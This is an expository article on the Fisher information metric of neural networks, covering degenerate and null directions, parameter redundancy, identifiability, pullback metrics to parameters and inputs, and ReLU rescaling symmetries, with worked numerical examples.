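# The Fisher information metric of neural networks: pullbacks, degeneracy and parameter redundancy

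## Measuring distance between networks by what they predict

The Fisher information metric measures the length of a small change in a statistical model's parameters by how much it alters the probabilities the model assigns to possible observations. A change that barely alters them is short, however far the parameters move. Statisticians devised the metric in the first half of the twentieth century for models with a few parameters. Applied to a neural network, it measures how different two nearby settings of the weights are by comparing their predictions. For most networks the metric is degenerate, meaning that some parameter changes have length zero because they don't affect the predictions. Many more have a length close to zero. The number and causes of these changes matter for training and for how much of a trained network one can remove.

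### Networks as families of distributions

A feed-forward neural network turns an input vector $x$ into an output vector through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's values by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases and applies a fixed non-linear function to every entry. The network's parameters are its weights and biases, collected into one vector $\theta$ with $P$ entries. Even small networks have many parameters. In *Optimal Pruning for Neural Architectures using Fisher Information Distances*, Berman, Fu and colleagues (2026) experimented on a digit recogniser with 55,050 parameters, which had 28 × 28 pixels of input, two hidden layers of 64 units and ten outputs.

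The realisation map sends each parameter vector $\theta$ to the function $f_\theta$ that the network computes with those parameters. The map is rarely one-to-one, since many parameter vectors can produce the same function.

A function returns numbers, whereas a comparison of predictions needs probabilities. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, obtains them by attaching an output distribution to the network, with the network's outputs as that distribution's parameters. When the target is a number, the usual choice is a Gaussian: the network's output is the mean, and the observed value is that mean plus noise. With this choice the squared error equals the negative log-probability up to a constant, so that, as Amari, in *Neural Learning in Structured Parameter Spaces*, pointed out, minimising the squared error is the same as maximising the likelihood.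 When the target is one of $C$ classes, the network produces $C$ numbers, the logits, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities:

$$p(y=c\mid x,\theta)=\frac{\exp f_\theta(x)_c}{\sum_{k=1}^{C}\exp f_\theta(x)_k}.$$

Each parameter setting $\theta$ determines one conditional distribution $p(y\mid x,\theta)$, and the architecture is a family of such distributions. The distribution of the inputs stays fixed while $\theta$ varies, because the family does not model it. Any distance between two parameter settings is therefore an average over inputs, and it can change when the input distribution does. For example, two networks that agree on every photograph of an animal may disagree on X-rays.

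### The Kullback-Leibler divergence and the Fisher matrix

The standard measure of how far a distribution $q$ lies from a distribution $p$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under $p$ of the logarithm of their ratio:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

Grosse (2021), in Chapter 3 of course notes on neural network training, explains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$ as the number of bits wasted by encoding data from $p$ with a code designed for $q$. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. It is not a true distance, because it is not symmetric in $p$ and $q$ and does not satisfy the triangle inequality.

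Steps of equal length in a network's output can change its predictions by very different amounts, which is a reason to measure steps by divergence instead. Suppose that a classifier with two classes gives the first class the probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is its single output. Raising $z$ from 0 to 1 moves the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, and the divergence, in natural logarithms, is 0.12. Raising $z$ from 6 to 7 moves the probability from 0.9975 to 0.9991, and the divergence is about 0.0009, less than a hundredth as large.

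The Fisher matrix comes from asking what the divergence looks like for a very small step $d$ in the parameters. Leaving the input aside for a moment, a Taylor expansion of $\log p_{\theta+d}(y)$ around $\theta$ gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\theta+d})=-\,d^\top\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log p_\theta(y)\big]-\tfrac12\,d^\top\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla^2\log p_\theta(y)\big]\,d+O(|d|^3),$$

where the averages run over $y$ drawn from $p_\theta$. Statisticians call the gradient $\nabla\log p_\theta(y)$ the score. Its average is zero, because $\sum_y p_\theta\,\nabla\log p_\theta=\sum_y\nabla p_\theta=\nabla 1=0$, and so the linear term vanishes. One can reach the same conclusion without calculation: the divergence is never negative and equals zero at $d=0$, so it has a minimum there and its slope must be zero. That leaves the quadratic term. Its matrix is the average of $-\nabla^2\log p_\theta$,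 and differentiating the identity $\sum_y p_\theta=1$ a second time shows that this average equals the average outer product of the score with itself. For a network, restoring the average over inputs, the Fisher matrix is

$$F(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(y\mid x,\theta)}\Big[\nabla\log p(y\mid x,\theta)\;\nabla\log p(y\mid x,\theta)^\top\Big],$$

and the expansion becomes

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\tfrac12\,d^\top F(\theta)\,d+O(|d|^3).$$

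The inner average runs over outputs drawn from the network's own predictions, whatever labels a training set may hold.

The factor of one half is the coefficient of the second-order Taylor term. By convention, the squared Fisher length of a step is $d^\top F d$, without the half, so the length is the square root of twice the KL divergence (*Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms*, 2011). The divergence is asymmetric, but Berman and colleagues note that the asymmetry enters only at third order, so it doesn't affect this approximation. In the two-class example, the Fisher matrix with respect to $z$ is the number $p(1-p)$. At $z=0$ this is 0.25, and the formula predicts a divergence of 0.125 for a step of length 1, compared with the true 0.120. At $z=6$ it predicts 0.0012, compared with the true 0.0009, because the formula holds for small steps and a step of 1 is not especially small.

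Writing the same model in other coordinates changes the entries of its Fisher matrix $F$. If $A$ holds the derivatives of the old parameters with respect to the new ones, the new matrix is $A^\top F A$. The Fisher length of a given step stays the same, because the step's coordinates change to compensate. By contrast, even a change of units can alter the step's Euclidean length in parameter space.

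*An elementary introduction to information geometry* (2018) traces the use of Fisher's matrix as a metric to Harold Hotelling's notes of 1929. C. R. Rao arrived at the idea independently in 1945, in a paper that, according to *Cramer-Rao Lower Bound and Information Geometry* (2013), introduced statisticians to the metric and to the distances found by adding up its lengths along a path. Neither had a theoretical reason for preferring this matrix to other candidates. Nikolai Čencov supplied one in a 1972 monograph, proving that the Fisher metric is, up to a constant factor, the only one that stays the same when one replaces the data with a summary that loses no information about the parameters. Shun-ichi Amari developed the geometry further, named the field information geometry in 1985, and later applied it to neural networks through the natural gradient. This training rule multiplies the ordinary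 gradient of the loss by $F^{-1}$ to descend most steeply per unit of change in the predictions. In *Natural Gradient Works Efficiently in Learning* (1998), Amari proved that learning from one example at a time by this rule is asymptotically as accurate as the best estimate from all the examples together. The rule requires $F$ to have an inverse, which it lacks if it assigns length zero to any direction.

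### Null directions in a model with two parameters

The Fisher matrix is symmetric, so it has $P$ mutually perpendicular eigenvectors. Each eigenvector $v$ satisfies $Fv=\lambda v$, meaning that the matrix scales $v$ by the eigenvalue $\lambda$ without turning it. If $v$ has unit length, a step of size $\varepsilon$ along it produces a divergence of about $\tfrac12\lambda\varepsilon^2$. The eigenvalue is then the squared length of $v$ under the Fisher metric, so it is never negative. Predictions change quickly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, called stiff directions, and slowly along those with small non-zero eigenvalues, called weak directions.

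A null direction is one with eigenvalue exactly zero:

$$v^\top F v=\mathbb{E}\big[(v^\top\nabla\log p)^2\big]=0.$$

An average of squares is zero only if every square is zero, apart from cases of probability zero. The predicted probability therefore has zero rate of change along a null direction, for every input and every output. The rank of the matrix is the number of non-zero eigenvalues, so $\operatorname{rank}F=P-\dim\{v:Fv=0\}$. Usage of the word "degeneracy" varies. *The Degeneracy Distillery* (2026) applies it to any direction with zero or very small curvature, which includes both null and weak directions. The distinction matters because a null direction reflects an exact property of the model, while the boundary between weak and stiff directions depends on a chosen threshold.

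The simplest model with a null direction has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and predicts

$$y=a\,b\,x+\text{Gaussian noise of variance }1.$$

One can think of it as a network with one hidden unit and no non-linearity: $a$ and $b$ are the two weights through which the signal passes. *Generalizing the Geometry of Model Merging Through Frechet Averages* (2026) uses the same model to exhibit a Fisher matrix with determinant zero. Suppose that the inputs have a mean square of 1. The log-probability is $-\tfrac12(y-abx)^2$ plus a constant, so the score is $(y-abx)$ times the vector $(bx,\,ax)$. The noise term $y-abx$ has mean square 1, and so has $x$, which leaves

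$$F=\begin{pmatrix}b^2&ab\\ab&a^2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying out confirms that $(b,a)$ and $(a,-b)$ are eigenvectors with eigenvalues $a^2+b^2$ and 0, respectively. Away from the origin the rank is 1, although the model has two parameters, because $y$ depends on them only through the product $ab$. The points with a given value of $ab$ form a hyperbola in the $(a,b)$ plane (the two axes if the value is zero), and all of them give the same function. The null direction $(a,-b)$ is tangent to that curve.

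For this model, the divergence between two parameter settings is exactly half the squared difference of their products $ab$, so we can check the geometry numerically. At $a=2$, $b=1$, the eigenvalues of the metric are 5 and 0. A step of length 0.1 in the stiff direction raises the product from 2 to about 2.228 and gives a divergence of 0.0259, close to the predicted $\tfrac12\cdot5\cdot0.01=0.025$. A step of the same length in the null direction lowers the product from 2 to 1.996 and gives a divergence of 0.000008. This is about three thousand times smaller but not zero, because the step is straight and the settings with product 2 lie on a hyperbola. Multiplying $a$ and dividing $b$ by the same nonzero number keeps the parameters on the hyperbola, so the function does not change.

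However, the stiff eigenvalue changes along the curve. The points $(2,1)$ and $(20,\,0.1)$ both have product 2 and so give identical predictions, but the non-zero eigenvalue is 5 at the first and 400.01 at the second. The eigenvalues therefore depend on both the function and how the parameters encode it. If the single parameter $c=ab$ replaced the original two, the Fisher matrix would be the number 1 everywhere.

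At the origin, $a=b=0$, both components of the score vanish, so the Fisher matrix is zero and its rank is 0, whereas the rank is 1 at every other point. The equivalent parameters with $ab=0$ form the two coordinate axes, which cross at the origin, so the set is not a smooth curve there. In this sense the origin is a singular point of the model. *A Differentiable Covariance Calculus for Linear Gaussian Bayesian Networks* (2026) uses the term more broadly, for any point where the Fisher matrix has less than full rank, and by that definition every point of the $(a,b)$ plane is singular.

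Adding a non-linearity removes only some of this degeneracy. Amari, Park and Ozeki (2006), in *Singularities Affect Dynamics of Learning in Neuromanifolds*, studied a network with a single hidden unit, whose output is $v\tanh(w\cdot x)$ plus Gaussian noise. (Their "neuromanifold" is the parameter space; other authors use the word for the set of functions an architecture can represent.) Doubling $v$ and halving $w$ now changes the function, so the two can no longer be traded off along a hyperbola, and a typical parameter vector has no null direction. But when either $v$ or $w$ is zero, $v\tanh(w\cdot x)$ is zero whatever the value of the other, so the Fisher matrix is degenerate. Training also slows down near these points.

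### Redundancy and identifiability

A model has parameter redundancy when fewer parameters would describe the same distributions locally. The product model is redundant because the single parameter $c$ can replace $a$ and $b$.

Ecologists met the same problem when estimating bird survival. *Methods for investigating parameter redundancy* (Gimenez, Viallefont and colleagues, 2004) analyses sightings of 294 marked dippers over seven years. Its model has twelve parameters, six for the probability that a bird survives the year and six for the probability that an observer sees it again. In the final year the two probabilities enter the model only as a product, because a bird that nobody saw may have died or may have been missed, and there are no later sightings to show which. The fitting software estimated both probabilities at 0.728, which gives a product of 0.53, but 0.59 and 0.9 fit the data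 equally well. One of the twelve eigenvalues of the matrix of second derivatives of the log-likelihood was close to zero, and the entries of its eigenvector showed that the redundancy involved those two probabilities.

Adding parameters to a model can remove redundancy. Gimenez and colleagues describe a redundant model of bird survival that stops being redundant when extra parameters let first-year survival vary from year to year. They also distinguish intrinsic redundancy, which comes from the model's structure, from extrinsic redundancy, which comes from gaps in a particular data set. The trade-off between $a$ and $b$ in the product model is intrinsic, because it remains however much data one collects. If every input happened to be $x=0$, the model would also have extrinsic redundancy, because the data would not determine even the product.

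A classical theorem links redundancy to the Fisher matrix. Econometricians call a parameter value locally identifiable if no other value in some neighbourhood of it gives the same distribution. Rothenberg (1971), in *Identification in Parametric Models*, proved under weak regularity conditions that a parameter value is locally identifiable exactly when the Fisher matrix there has full rank. The theorem covers regular points, around which the rank is constant. In the product model, every point except the origin is regular with rank 1, so no such point is locally identifiable, consistent with the hyperbolas described earlier.

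A full-rank Fisher matrix rules out equivalent parameters only locally, so many copies of the same function can still exist elsewhere in parameter space. In the network with one tanh unit, for example, changing the signs of both $v$ and $w$ gives a distant parameter vector that computes the same function. *Cramér-Rao Bounds for Blind Multichannel Estimation* (2017) makes the same distinction in signal processing, where an unknown scale factor forces the Fisher matrix to be singular but an unknown sign need not.

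At irregular points, a non-singular matrix still guarantees local identifiability, but a singular one no longer rules it out. *Identification in Parametric Models* (2022), a later note with the same main title as Rothenberg's article, illustrates this with a Gaussian of variance 1 whose mean is $\theta^2$. Its Fisher matrix is $4\theta^2$, which is zero at $\theta=0$. Yet every other value of $\theta$ gives a different mean from $\theta=0$, so zero is identifiable. The divergence from $\theta=0$ to $\theta=t$ is $\tfrac12t^4$, which is positive but has no quadratic term. The Fisher matrix is also zero at the origin of the product model, so only the higher-order terms of the divergence distinguish the two cases. In the product model, a step from the origin to $(t,t)$ also gives a divergence of $\tfrac12t^4$, but a step along either axis gives none, so the origin is not identifiable.

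## How the metric is carried back from outputs to parameters and inputs

A network's parameters affect its predictions only through the outputs of its last layer. The Fisher matrix can therefore be computed in two stages, first finding how a parameter step changes those outputs and then measuring how much that changes the predictions. A step has zero length if it leaves the outputs unchanged, or if the change in outputs leaves the predictions unchanged, so the two stages show where null directions come from. The same method works for steps in the input.

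### Pushing a step forward and measuring it

Fix one input $x$ and let $z=f_\theta(x)$ be the vector of $C$ outputs. The Jacobian $J(x)$ has $C$ rows and $P$ columns, and holds the derivative of each output with respect to each parameter. A small parameter step $d$ changes the outputs by about $J(x)\,d$, which mathematicians call the push-forward of $d$. Next, choose a metric on the outputs, meaning a symmetric matrix $G(z)$ that assigns the squared length $u^\top G u$ to a small output change $u$. Setting $u=J(x)\,d$ gives the step a squared length of $d^\top J^\top G J\,d$, and averaging over inputs gives the matrix

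$$F(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[J(x)^\top\,G(z)\,J(x)\big].$$

This matrix is the pullback of the output metric to the parameters. As Grosse explains, one can push steps forward through a map and pull metrics back through it even when the map has no inverse. That makes the construction suitable for networks, in which many parameter vectors produce the same outputs. Strictly speaking, the term "pullback metric" requires a Jacobian that sends no non-zero step to zero, and Sun (2025), in *Deterministic Bounds and Random Estimates of Metric Tensors on Neuromanifolds*, notes that deep networks typically fail this condition. The result is then a degenerate metric. (The neuromanifold of Sun's title is the parameter space.)

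The formula agrees with the earlier definition of the Fisher matrix if $G$ is the Fisher matrix of the output distribution with respect to $z$. By the chain rule, the score with respect to the parameters is $J^\top$ times the score with respect to the outputs. The expected outer product of the parameter score is therefore $J^\top\,\mathbb{E}_y[\nabla_z\log p\;\nabla_z\log p^\top]\,J$, and the middle factor is $G$.

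### The output metrics for regression and classification

For regression with Gaussian noise of variance 1, $\log p(y\mid z)=-\tfrac12|y-z|^2$ plus a constant. The score with respect to $z$ is $y-z$, which is the noise. Its components are independent with variance 1, so $G$ is the identity matrix and $F$ reduces to $\mathbb{E}_x[J^\top J]$. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ instead, $G$ and $F$ are both divided by $\sigma^2$. The length of a parameter step is then the root-mean-square change in the network's outputs, in units of $\sigma$.

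For a softmax classifier, $\log p(y\mid z)=z_y-\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$. Differentiating gives the score $e_y-p$, where $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities and $e_y$ has a 1 in position $y$ and zeros elsewhere. The average of $e_y$ is $p$ and the average of $e_ye_y^\top$ is the diagonal matrix with the entries of $p$, so

$$G=\mathbb{E}_y\big[(e_y-p)(e_y-p)^\top\big]=\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^\top.$$

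Multiplying out $u^\top G u$ gives $\sum_i p_iu_i^2-\big(\sum_i p_iu_i\big)^2$, which is the variance of $u_i$ when class $i$ is drawn with probability $p_i$. A change $u$ in the logits is therefore long if it moves likely classes by different amounts. It has length zero if it moves every class by the same amount, because adding a constant to every logit multiplies every $e^{z_k}$ by the same factor, which cancels in the softmax.

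A parameter direction $v$ is null if $J(x)\,v$ has length zero under $G$ for every input, except possibly a set of inputs with probability zero. In regression this requires $J(x)\,v=0$, so the outputs don't change to first order. In classification it only requires that all the logits change by the same amount, which may differ between inputs. For example, the last layer of the digit recogniser with 55,050 parameters computes ten logits from 64 hidden values, using a row of 64 weights and one bias for each logit. Adding the same 64 numbers to every row, and the same number to every bias, shifts all ten logits for a given image by the same amount. These changes form a 65-dimensional space of null directions at every setting of the weights. If the same network were fitted by squared error, these directions would generally not be null, because they would change its outputs.

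The softmax metric also becomes small when the predictions are confident. Sun shows that the eigenvalues of $G$ sum to $1-\sum_i p_i^2$. With ten equally likely classes the sum is 0.9, but if one class has probability 0.99 it is less than 0.02. Large changes in the logits can therefore have almost no length for a classifier that is nearly certain about most of its inputs. These directions are weak rather than null, because their eigenvalues reach zero only in the limit of complete certainty.

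### A worked example with three classes

Consider a classifier with one number $x$ as input and four parameters, whose three logits are

$$z=(abx+c,\;\;dx+c,\;\;c).$$

Suppose that $x=1$ and that the parameters are $a=b=1$ and $c=d=0$. The logits are $(1,0,0)$ and the probabilities about $(0.576,\,0.212,\,0.212)$. The output metric and the Jacobian, with columns in the order $a,b,c,d$, are

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}0.244&-0.122&-0.122\\-0.122&0.167&-0.045\\-0.122&-0.045&0.167\end{pmatrix},\qquad J=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&0\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&0\end{pmatrix},$$

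and their product is

$$F=J^\top GJ=\begin{pmatrix}0.244&0.244&0&-0.122\\0.244&0.244&0&-0.122\\0&0&0&0\\-0.122&-0.122&0&0.167\end{pmatrix}.$$

The Jacobian has rank 3 and the Fisher matrix has rank 2. Raising $a$ and lowering $b$ by the same small amount leaves the logits unchanged to first order, so $J$ itself sends this direction to zero. Raising $c$ moves all three logits by the same amount, so $J$ preserves the step but $G$ assigns it no length. Both directions stay null whatever the distribution of $x$, as long as $a=b$. (For other values the first direction is $(a,-b)$, as in the product model.)

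The non-zero eigenvalues of $F$ are 0.564 and 0.092. Raising $d$ by 0.1 checks one entry of $F$: the exact divergence is 0.00085, and $F$ predicts 0.00084.

Now let $a=b=3$. The first logit is 9 and its class has probability 0.99975. The derivatives of that logit with respect to $a$ and $b$ have tripled, which alone would make the corresponding entries of $F$ nine times larger. But the output metric has shrunk by much more, so the two eigenvalues drop to 0.0045 and 0.00006, although the rank is still 2.

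### What survives a change of coordinates

A change of parameters turns $F$ into $A^\top FA$, where $A$ is the matrix of derivatives. If $A$ is invertible, a direction $w$ in the new coordinates is null exactly when $Aw$ is null in the old ones. The two null spaces therefore have the same dimension, so the rank does not depend on the coordinates.

The non-zero eigenvalues do depend on the parameter coordinates, because they measure Fisher length relative to Euclidean length, which changes with the units. Grosse considers a linear regression in which one input is a time in minutes. Measuring it in seconds multiplies the input by 60, so a weight 60 times smaller gives the same predictions. The Fisher matrix entry for that weight becomes $60^2=3600$ times larger. The effective learning rate of gradient descent changes by the same factor, although the problem is the same.

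A similar choice arises inside a network, where a tanh unit can replace one with the logistic activation function $1/(1+e^{-t})$ because the two functions differ only by scaling and shifting. In Ollivier's *Riemannian metrics for neural networks I*, the conversion from logistic to tanh divides each connecting weight by 4 and sets the new bias to half the old bias plus a quarter of the sum of the old weights. This makes the Fisher entry for a bias four times as large.

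As in the product model, the eigenvalues can differ between two parameter vectors that compute the same function. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so multiplying its incoming weights and bias by a positive number $c$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$ leaves the function unchanged. *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (Matveev, Esser and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the diagonal matrix $D$ performs this rescaling, the Jacobian becomes $JD^{-1}$ and the matrix $J^\top J$ becomes $D^{-1}J^\top JD^{-1}$. The rank stays the same but the eigenvalues generally change, which underlies a well-known objection to measuring generalisation by flatness. The number of null directions is therefore a property of the model at that point, whereas the number of eigenvalues below 0.001 also depends on the parametrisation.

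### Why use the Fisher metric on the outputs?

Ollivier's construction can start from any metric on the final output, and the pullback is always independent of the parametrisation. This independence alone therefore does not single out the Fisher metric. Čencov's theorem uses a further condition, which concerns changes to the data.

A summary of the data is a sufficient statistic if, given its value, the remaining details have the same distribution under every member of the model. The original theorem, as stated in *Chentsov's theorem for exponential families* (Dowty, 2017), concerns metrics defined on all models whose data can take only finitely many values. If passing to any sufficient statistic preserves every length, the metric is the Fisher metric multiplied by a constant. The restatement in *The uniqueness of the Fisher metric as information metric* (2013) also requires the metric to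 be continuous, and notes that Čencov worked only with distributions that give every outcome a positive probability. This restriction is necessary because a small change $u$ in the probabilities has squared Fisher length $\sum_i u_i^2/p_i$, which is undefined if some $p_i$ is zero.

A coin toss illustrates the condition. Let the two outcomes have probability 0.5 each, and let these probabilities change at the rate $u=(0.1,-0.1)$. The squared Fisher length of $u$ is $0.01/0.5+0.01/0.5=0.04$. If a second fair coin is tossed and recorded whenever the first outcome occurs, there are three outcomes, with probabilities $(0.25,\,0.25,\,0.5)$, and the same change becomes $(0.05,\,0.05,\,-0.1)$. The second toss carries no information about the model, and the squared Fisher length is still $0.01+0.01+0.02=0.04$, but the squared Euclidean length falls from 0.02 to 0.015.

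*Information geometry and sufficient statistics* (2012) proves uniqueness on finite data spaces from a weaker requirement, that the metric never grows when one processes the data, possibly adding randomness. Invariance under summaries that lose no information then follows, because one can turn the data into the summary and back.

The restriction to finitely many outcomes excludes Gaussian regression, and later authors relaxed it by making other assumptions. Dowty reports that Ay and colleagues extended the theorem to data spaces that are smooth manifolds, but required invariance under all sufficient statistics, even discontinuous ones. Bauer and colleagues required invariance only under smooth invertible changes of the data, but considered the space of all smooth positive densities on a compact manifold of dimension 2 or more. Dowty objects that neither result rules out another natural metric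 on a particular model. His own theorem covers a single exponential family, such as the Gaussian or categorical distributions, together with the families formed by repeated independent observations. He uses the central limit theorem to show that the Fisher metric is again the only one, up to a constant factor, that is invariant under repeated independent sampling and under the family's canonical sufficient statistics.

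Neural networks model outputs given inputs instead of a single distribution. Lebanon (2012), in *An Extended Čencov-Campbell Characterization of Conditional Information Geometry*, observes that Čencov's theorem does not apply directly to such conditional models. He proves a version for finite sets of inputs and outputs, in which the Fisher metric takes a product form with one factor for each input, but adds that infinite sets present serious difficulties.

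These theorems concern metrics on distributions, so they give a reason for choosing $G$ but don't show that training with the resulting $F$ works best. Grosse advises against preferring the Fisher metric automatically, and sees a case for using Euclidean distance between logits in classification. The choice matters less for null directions than for weak ones, because any metric that gives a positive length to every non-zero change in the probabilities leads to the same null directions in the parameters. Čencov's condition fixes the relative sizes of the non-zero lengths.

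### Links to the loss curvature and the tangent kernel

The Hessian of the training loss is its matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves around a parameter vector. For $N$ training examples with loss $\ell(z_i,y_i)$ on example $i$, differentiating twice with the chain rule gives

$$\nabla^2L=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N J_i^\top H_i\,J_i\;+\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\sum_{k=1}^C\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k}(z_i,y_i)\;\nabla^2_\theta f_\theta(x_i)_k.$$

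Here $J_i$ is the Jacobian at the $i$-th input, and $H_i$ holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. The first sum is the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix. Optimisers often use it in place of the Hessian because, for a convex loss, it has no negative eigenvalues.

For half the squared error, $H_i$ is the identity, the same as the Gaussian output metric. For the usual classification loss, $-\log p(y\mid z)=-z_y+\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$, the label appears only in the linear term, so it vanishes on the second differentiation, leaving $H_i=\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^\top$. In both cases the Gauss-Newton matrix equals the Fisher matrix averaged over the training inputs. This equality depends on what one treats as the output. Ollivier notes that it holds for exponential families in their canonical parameters, which for a classifier are the logits, whereas using the probabilities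 would give a different $H_i$.

The second sum weights the curvature of the network's outputs by the slope of the loss. For squared error, the slope is the residual $z_i-y_i$, so the sum is zero if the network fits every example perfectly. In classification, the slope is $p-e_y$, which approaches zero as the network becomes certain of the right answer but never reaches it with finite logits. The Fisher matrix also shrinks as the fit improves, so it may not dominate the second sum.

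The product model $y=abx$ shows how much the residual can matter. With one input $x=1$, a target $t$ and half the squared error as the loss, the Hessian is

$$\begin{pmatrix}b^2&ab\\ab&a^2\end{pmatrix}+(ab-t)\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

A null direction of the Fisher matrix $F$ is not always a flat direction of the loss. At $a=2$, $b=1$, $F$ has the null direction $(2,-1)$, whatever the target. If the target is 2, the residual is zero and the loss has no curvature in that direction. If the target is 3, the curvature is 0.8 per unit length squared, and if it is 0, the curvature is $-1.6$. The curvature arises because a straight step along the null direction leaves the hyperbola of equivalent parameters by an amount quadratic in the step length. When the fit is not perfect, the loss changes linearly with that departure, and so quadratically with the step.

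Comparing the network with itself removes the residual. Matveev and colleagues define a behavioural loss as half the mean squared difference between the outputs of a network and those of a fixed reference copy on $n$ chosen inputs. At the reference parameters the difference is zero for every input, so the Hessian of this loss is exactly $\tfrac1n J^\top J$, where $J$ consists of the Jacobians for all $n$ inputs stacked vertically and has $nC$ rows. This Hessian equals the Fisher matrix for outputs with Gaussian noise of variance 1.

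Multiplying the same two factors in the opposite order gives the neural tangent kernel, $K=\tfrac1n JJ^\top$, which has a row and a column for each output on each input. The entry for two outputs is the inner product of their parameter gradients, scaled by $1/n$, so it measures how much a gradient step on one output changes the other. If $\tfrac1nJ^\top J\,v=\lambda v$ with $\lambda\neq0$, then multiplying both sides by $J$ gives $K(Jv)=\lambda(Jv)$. The converse follows in the same way by multiplying by $J^\top$, so the Fisher matrix for squared error and the tangent kernel have the same non-zero eigenvalues. Some authors omit the factor $1/n$, which multiplies every eigenvalue of the kernel by $n$. For a softmax classifier, the same correspondence holds after multiplying each input's Jacobian by the square root of its output metric.

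Because the eigenvalues are shared, the rank is at most the smaller of $P$ and $nC$. Matveev and colleagues measured digit classifiers on 10,000 images with ten logits each, so the kernel had 100,000 rows. Their network with two hidden layers of 128 units has 118,282 parameters, which leaves at least 18,282 null directions whatever its weights. This redundancy is extrinsic because it comes from the limited data, and more images could reduce it. The bound is tighter with the softmax metric, because each image adds at most nine to the rank instead of ten.

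### Carrying the metric back to the inputs

The same construction applies to changes in the input. If the weights are fixed and $J_x$ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the input, then $J_x^\top GJ_x$ gives the squared length of a small input change, measured by how far it moves the prediction. This metric is defined at one input at a time, so it requires no average over inputs.

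This metric is degenerate whenever the inputs have more dimensions than the outputs, because its rank cannot exceed the number of outputs. For example, an image of a digit has 784 pixels, and a softmax over ten classes gives an output metric of rank at most 9. At every image, at least 775 independent directions therefore leave the predicted probabilities unchanged to first order. *Pullback Bundles and the Geometry of Learning* (2023) pulls the Fisher metric back to both inputs and parameters, and connects the input directions with the largest eigenvalues to adversarial attacks, which look for the small change to an input that alters the output most.

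In *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks I. Theoretical foundations*, Benfenati and Marta (2022) use the null directions to find sets of inputs with the same output. They define the length of a curve in input space by adding up the lengths of its small steps under the pulled-back metric, and show that it equals the length of the corresponding curve in output space. A curve that always follows null directions has zero length, so the output stays constant along it. Two inputs belong to the same equivalence class if such a curve connects them.

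For a linear map the classes are easy to find. Their example sends three inputs to two outputs:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2&2\\3&1&5\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^\top A=\begin{pmatrix}10&5&17\\5&5&9\\17&9&29\end{pmatrix}.$$

The pulled-back metric $A^\top A$ has rank 2, and its null direction is $(8,1,-5)$. Every straight line in that direction is an equivalence class. A second example is a network of softplus units, which apply the smooth function $\ln(1+e^t)$. The network computes $\ln\big(1+(1+e^{2x_0+x_1})^4\big)$ from two inputs. The entries of its metric vary from point to point, but the null direction is $(1,-2)$ everywhere. The lines in this direction, along which $2x_0+x_1$ is constant, are the level curves of the function. For networks without such a simple formula, the method is to compute the null eigenvectors at a point, take a small step along one and repeat.

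The method treats two inputs as equivalent only if a path of constant output connects them, so inputs in separate pieces of a level set belong to different classes even though their outputs are identical. Benfenati and Marta also assume smooth, invertible activation functions and weight matrices of full rank, which excludes ReLU networks. They list softmax among the permitted layers, although softmax is invertible only if one of the $C$ logits is fixed as a reference.

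*Pullback Bundles and the Geometry of Learning* points out that the null directions fit together into smooth sets only if the null space has the same dimension at every input. Full-rank weight matrices do not always guarantee this. For example, a network with one input, two logistic hidden units and the output $s(x+1)-s(x-1)$, where $s$ is the logistic function, has full-rank weight matrices. But its output rises to a peak at $x=0$ and then falls, so the metric has rank 0 there and rank 1 everywhere else. The rank can drop because the hidden layer is wider than the input. If no layer is wider than the one before it, full-rank weights and invertible activations keep the rank constant.

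Benfenati and Marta apply the same procedure to the parameters of a first layer while holding the input fixed. In their example, a softplus unit receives $ax_0+bx_1+d$. With one input $(x_0,x_1)$, two of the three dimensions of $(a,b,d)$ are null, because many combinations of parameters give the same sum. A different second input generally removes one of these null dimensions, and a third input that is not on the line through the first two removes the other. A null direction of the Fisher matrix must be null for every input in the distribution, which is a much stronger condition than being null for one input.

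For the same network, one pullback can be degenerate when the other is not. The product model $y=abx$ has redundant parameters, yet if $ab$ is not zero, every change to its input changes its output. A single tanh unit with output $v\tanh(w_1x_1+w_2x_2)$ typically has no null direction in its three parameters, given enough different inputs, but moving the input at right angles to $(w_1,w_2)$ leaves the output unchanged. A null parameter direction indicates redundant parameters, at least at a regular point, while a null input direction is a property of the function itself that rewriting the parameters cannot remove.

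## Exact redundancy: parameter changes that leave the function unchanged

Some null directions exist at every setting of the weights, because the architecture can represent the same function with many different weights. Others appear only at particular settings, or only when the data are limited. In a ReLU network with the same layer sizes as the 55,050-parameter digit recogniser, the architecture alone accounts for fewer than 200 null directions at a typical setting, whereas there would be at least 54,050 with a training set of 100 images.

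### Rescaling a ReLU unit

A ReLU unit with incoming weights $w$, bias $b$ and outgoing weight $a$ contributes $a\,\sigma(w\cdot x+b)$ to the next layer, where $\sigma$ is the ReLU function. The rescaling described earlier, which multiplies $w$ and $b$ by a positive number $c$ and divides $a$ by $c$, preserves this contribution because $\sigma(ct)=c\,\sigma(t)$. As $c$ varies, the parameter vectors $(cw,\,cb,\,a/c)$ trace out a curve, and every point on it gives the same function. This curve is a symmetry orbit, a set of parameter vectors that one can transform into one another without changing the function. Setting $c=e^t$ and differentiating at $t=0$ gives its tangent vector,

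$$v=(w,\,b,\,-a).$$

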